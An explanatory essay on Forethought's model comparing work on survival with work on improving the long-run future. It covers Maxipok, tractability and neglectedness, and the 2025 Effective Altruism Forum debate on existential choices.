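So if a rescue was needed, the value of the future falls from 10% to 1.9%. A percentage point of S is then worth about a fifth as much as it seemed, and a percentage point of F is worth 42 times as much as one of S, rather than 8 times.

The 10% is a simple average of the two states, but well-run worlds survive more often. The average surviving future is therefore worth about 12%, and the drop is slightly steeper than in Forethought's figures.

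The result also assumes that the work removes the same proportion of the risk in both states. If it instead lowered the risk by one percentage point in each, the extra survivors would be worth 10% on average and there would be no penalty. Some safeguards might even work best in well-run worlds, because a stockpile of protective equipment is of little use to a government too disorganised to hand it out.

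The link could also run the other way. If computers can in principle get far more out of each calculation than they do now, AI could become dangerous sooner, but a surviving civilisation could create more value with the same resources. Forethought thinks the first argument is stronger but calls this debatable.

When survival is unlikely, the link makes work on F harder to plan. If the ordinary course of events ends in catastrophe, civilisation survives mostly in strange futures, such as those where a coup stopped AI development or a war destroyed the data centres. A policy designed for today's governments and companies might be useless or harmful in those futures.

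### Maxipok and the two clusters

Bostrom's Maxipok rule tells people acting for the impartial good to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In the model's terms, they should raise S and not worry about F. MacAskill and Assadi argue against this in *Beyond Existential Risk*. If an action changes S₀ to S₁ and F₀ to F₁, it changes the expected value by

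(S₁ − S₀)F₀ + S₁(F₁ − F₀)

They call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. Maxipok is a good guide to the most important decisions only if the actions with the greatest total impact also have close to the greatest existential impact.

In the main counterexample to Maxipok, small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. Measured as a share of F₀, the gain from lower extinction risk is 0.01 and the loss from authoritarian control is 0.05, so the government does more harm than good, yet following Maxipok would mean creating it. Given a 5% loss of value, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk above 5%.

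Maxipok would be safe to follow if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and if no one could change that. Trajectory impact would then always be small. MacAskill and Assadi examine three arguments for the claim that likely futures fall into these two clusters.

Bostrom's idea is that good enough civilisations move towards the best course, so a civilisation able to achieve 1% of the possible value will end up with 90% of it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care about it.

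Another possibility is that value has a ceiling low enough for most surviving civilisations to nearly reach. The ceiling would also have to be well above the value of today's world, or there would be little to gain from the long-run future. If badness has no limit, surviving futures could still range from excellent to terrible.

The third argument relies on fat tails, which in MacAskill and Assadi's version means that other likely uses of resources average less than a thousandth of the value of the best. They note that perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and that there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too. They also ask whether you would prefer ten years as good as the best experiences of your life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is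 about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option thinks the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times better than the best they have known. MacAskill and Assadi say this preference may reflect a lack of imagination, and they remain agnostic.

Even if this third argument is right, dividing space between groups that use it well and groups that waste it would produce futures in between. But dividing it among very many groups could produce two clusters again. Suppose 10,000 groups each have an independent 10% chance of using their share perfectly and otherwise waste it. The total will almost always be between 0.09 and 0.11, so futures cluster around 0 and 0.1. Even then, Maxipok follows only if nobody can change the value of the upper cluster, and doubling each group's chance of using its share well would double that value.

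Some readers thought the essay argued against too strong a version of the rule. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. Rivals such as the United States and China may also find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on what to build. One reader defended a weaker claim about clusters, that most lock-ins that predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes leave it with less than a tenth of the value it would otherwise have had. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so people following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

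Counting early lock-ins as catastrophes changes the comparison a good deal. Suppose S is 0.8, and a surviving civilisation has a 40% chance of an early lock-in worth 0.01 and a 60% chance of an open future worth 0.15. F is then 0.094 and the ratio is 39. If the lock-ins count as catastrophes, S falls to 0.48, F rises to 0.15 and the ratio drops to 5. Much of the apparent advantage of working on F came from preventing lock-ins, which both sides want to do. However, the weaker claim gives no reason to ignore the quality of the open futures, which still lose 85% of the achievable value. Nobody has shown that most lock-ins are as destructive as the claim requires, and the world government in the counterexample loses only 5% of the achievable value.

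MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%. Preventing extinction would still qualify, but so might a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or a rule that treaties on digital minds expire unless governments renew them.

### Neglectedness and tractability

The ratio compares solving the same proportion of each problem, but the same effort may solve a larger proportion of one than of the other. Effort usually achieves more on a problem that is neglected, where few people are working, or tractable, where extra work produces more progress.

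Forethought guesses that F is 10 to 100 times as neglected as S. As people realise how serious the risks to their lives are, they should become willing to pay a lot to reduce them. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country is worth $10,000 per person, or over $1 trillion in total. But hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people use distant galaxies well.

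Participants in the symposium doubted that the $10 million figure can support this argument. Christopher Clay noted that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, which suggests to him that they want to avoid blame. Tremlett thought the figure was a measure for much smaller trade-offs. Forethought doesn't expect anyone to spend the full amount, and its argument depends only on the weaker claim that people care more about staying alive than about distant galaxies.

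F as a whole is less obviously neglected. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), the commenter OllieBase pointed out that almost every political movement is trying to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that most of them assume the world will keep working roughly as it has for the past 50 years, and that few people are planning for a time when AGI is commonplace. In the symposium, the philanthropic adviser Tyler John described attempts to change the long-run trajectory as bids for power by people with particular values, who must compete with everyone else who wants power. He concluded that the most neglected changes are those that would not shift power until much later.

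Forethought thinks low tractability is the most likely reason its case for work on F would fail. A company or foundation can reduce the risk of a pandemic by stockpiling equipment, without asking anyone's permission. Rights for digital minds or rules for dividing outer space usually need legislation, often in many countries, and people who profit from current arrangements may oppose it. Forethought guesses that work on F is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, which roughly cancels its advantage in neglectedness.

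That would leave the ratio of about 100 from scale alone, but Forethought concludes only that F is "at least in the same ballpark" as S. This caution seems right because each of the three figures could easily be off by a factor of ten.

Forethought also argues that tractability varies less than scale or neglectedness. Suppose each doubling of resources normally solves 10% of a problem. If a problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving another 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. If it is ten times more tractable, one doubling solves the whole problem. Few large, neglected problems should be at either extreme.

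This reasoning assumes that people can tell progress from harm, which David Manheim (2025) doubts in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*. He thinks we know the main sources of existential risk and have some ways to reduce them, if only by not creating them. But the possible futures after survival are open-ended, and the same intervention might help in some and do harm in others. If the good and bad effects are equally likely and equally large, the expected progress is zero, however neglected the problem is.

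Shiller answered that AI will make it easier to build institutions that keep pursuing the same goals for a very long time. That would make their effects last, but it would not show which goals are good. Another commenter, Nick Laing, listed movements that did improve the future, including the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage, and noted that most of them did so by changing laws and norms in their own time. These successes are better evidence for working on concrete reforms with clear benefits today than for trying to steer the next million years.

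Decisions about distant space will arise after AI has become very powerful, so AI systems may do most of the useful work, and anything people do now is more likely to prove irrelevant. Forethought accepts that this could reduce the value of early work by 90%, which would lower a ratio of 36 to 3.6. New fields also take years to develop, so attention may come too late to matter. Forethought wrote in August 2025 that work on F looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away. The faster AI development that METR reported at Anthropic in late 2026 strengthens this objection.

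Forethought's main reason for optimism is the history of AI safety. A decade ago, MacAskill and Trammell doubted that anyone could make progress in the field, and it had almost no organisations to work for or donate to. It now has dozens. Researchers began with small versions of the problem in existing AI systems, and Forethought suggests doing the same for F. For example, rules about mining asteroids could set precedents for dividing up star systems. The history of AI safety shows that a speculative topic can become a working field. It is weaker evidence that such a field will succeed, because nobody yet knows how much AI safety research has lowered the risk.

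A break-even test shows how much F would have to rise for work on flourishing to match work on survival. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, cutting existential risk by 1% would raise S to 0.802. The same effort spent on F would do as much good if it raised F from 0.1 to 0.10025. This increase is small, but F depends on everything that could go wrong in every surviving future, and it is hard to name a project that could be relied on to achieve it.

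### If the future may be worse than extinction

If F is negative, raising S does harm, but raising F still helps as long as S is above zero. Someone unsure whether F is positive or negative therefore has a reason to prefer improving the future to making survival more likely, provided they can tell what would improve it.

F can be positive overall even when the futures that people save by preventing catastrophes are bad. MacAskill notes that high existential risk may go together with a high risk of threats and vast suffering. If F in the badly-run state of Forethought's example were −3% instead of 1%, the average of the two states would still be 8%, but the expected value given that a rescue was needed would be

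0.95 × (−0.03) + 0.05 × 0.19 = −0.019

In the discussion thread, John Salter argued that the far future is probably negative on its current course, so reducing extinction risk only increases the harm. Colbourn asked why Salter did not then try to make extinction more likely. Salter replied that this would break good rules, such as those against lying and killing. Someone who shares Salter's forecast can, without contradiction, work to improve the future instead. A small chance that F is negative is also a weak reason to stop preventing catastrophes, because they would kill people who want to live.

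### The 2025 debate

The symposium and the discussion thread were part of *Existential Choices Debate Week*, which the Effective Altruism Forum held from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants marked how far they agreed that, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction than to increase the value of futures where we survive. The Forum's round-up, *Best of: Existential Choices Week*, shows the final vote as an image, without figures, so the participants' reasons are more informative than the result.

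They repeatedly raised tractability. A commenter called Buck thought that increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett, who ran the event, agreed that it was hard and was also uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure there is one, because a vision that seemed harmless a century ago would probably look bad today.

The votes would be hard to interpret even with exact figures, because participants understood the question differently. The organisers defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so a world in which AI killed every human and built its own civilisation might not count as extinction. MacAskill pointed out during the week that, under this definition, most work on AI safety improves futures in which intelligent life survives. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with the statement partly for this reason, while William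 Kiely ignored the definition and agreed. In the symposium, Moorhouse put the chance of literal extinction under this definition at much less than 1% this century. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return towards it at perhaps 1% to 5%. In the model described here, by contrast, an AI takeover that leaves almost nothing of value lowers S, whether or not the AI counts as intelligent life.

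A forum user called jackva questioned the point of the debate because few projects predictably affect only survival or only the value of the future. The model can still help compare mixed projects. Suppose that research on making AI systems trustworthy would raise S by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.8, and F by 0.05 percentage points, from 0.1. The gain from survival is 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001, and the gain from flourishing is about 0.0005 × 0.8, or 0.0004. The change in F is half as large but provides four-fifths of the benefit, so researchers choosing between two such projects should consider how each would affect futures in which AI never threatens anyone's survival.
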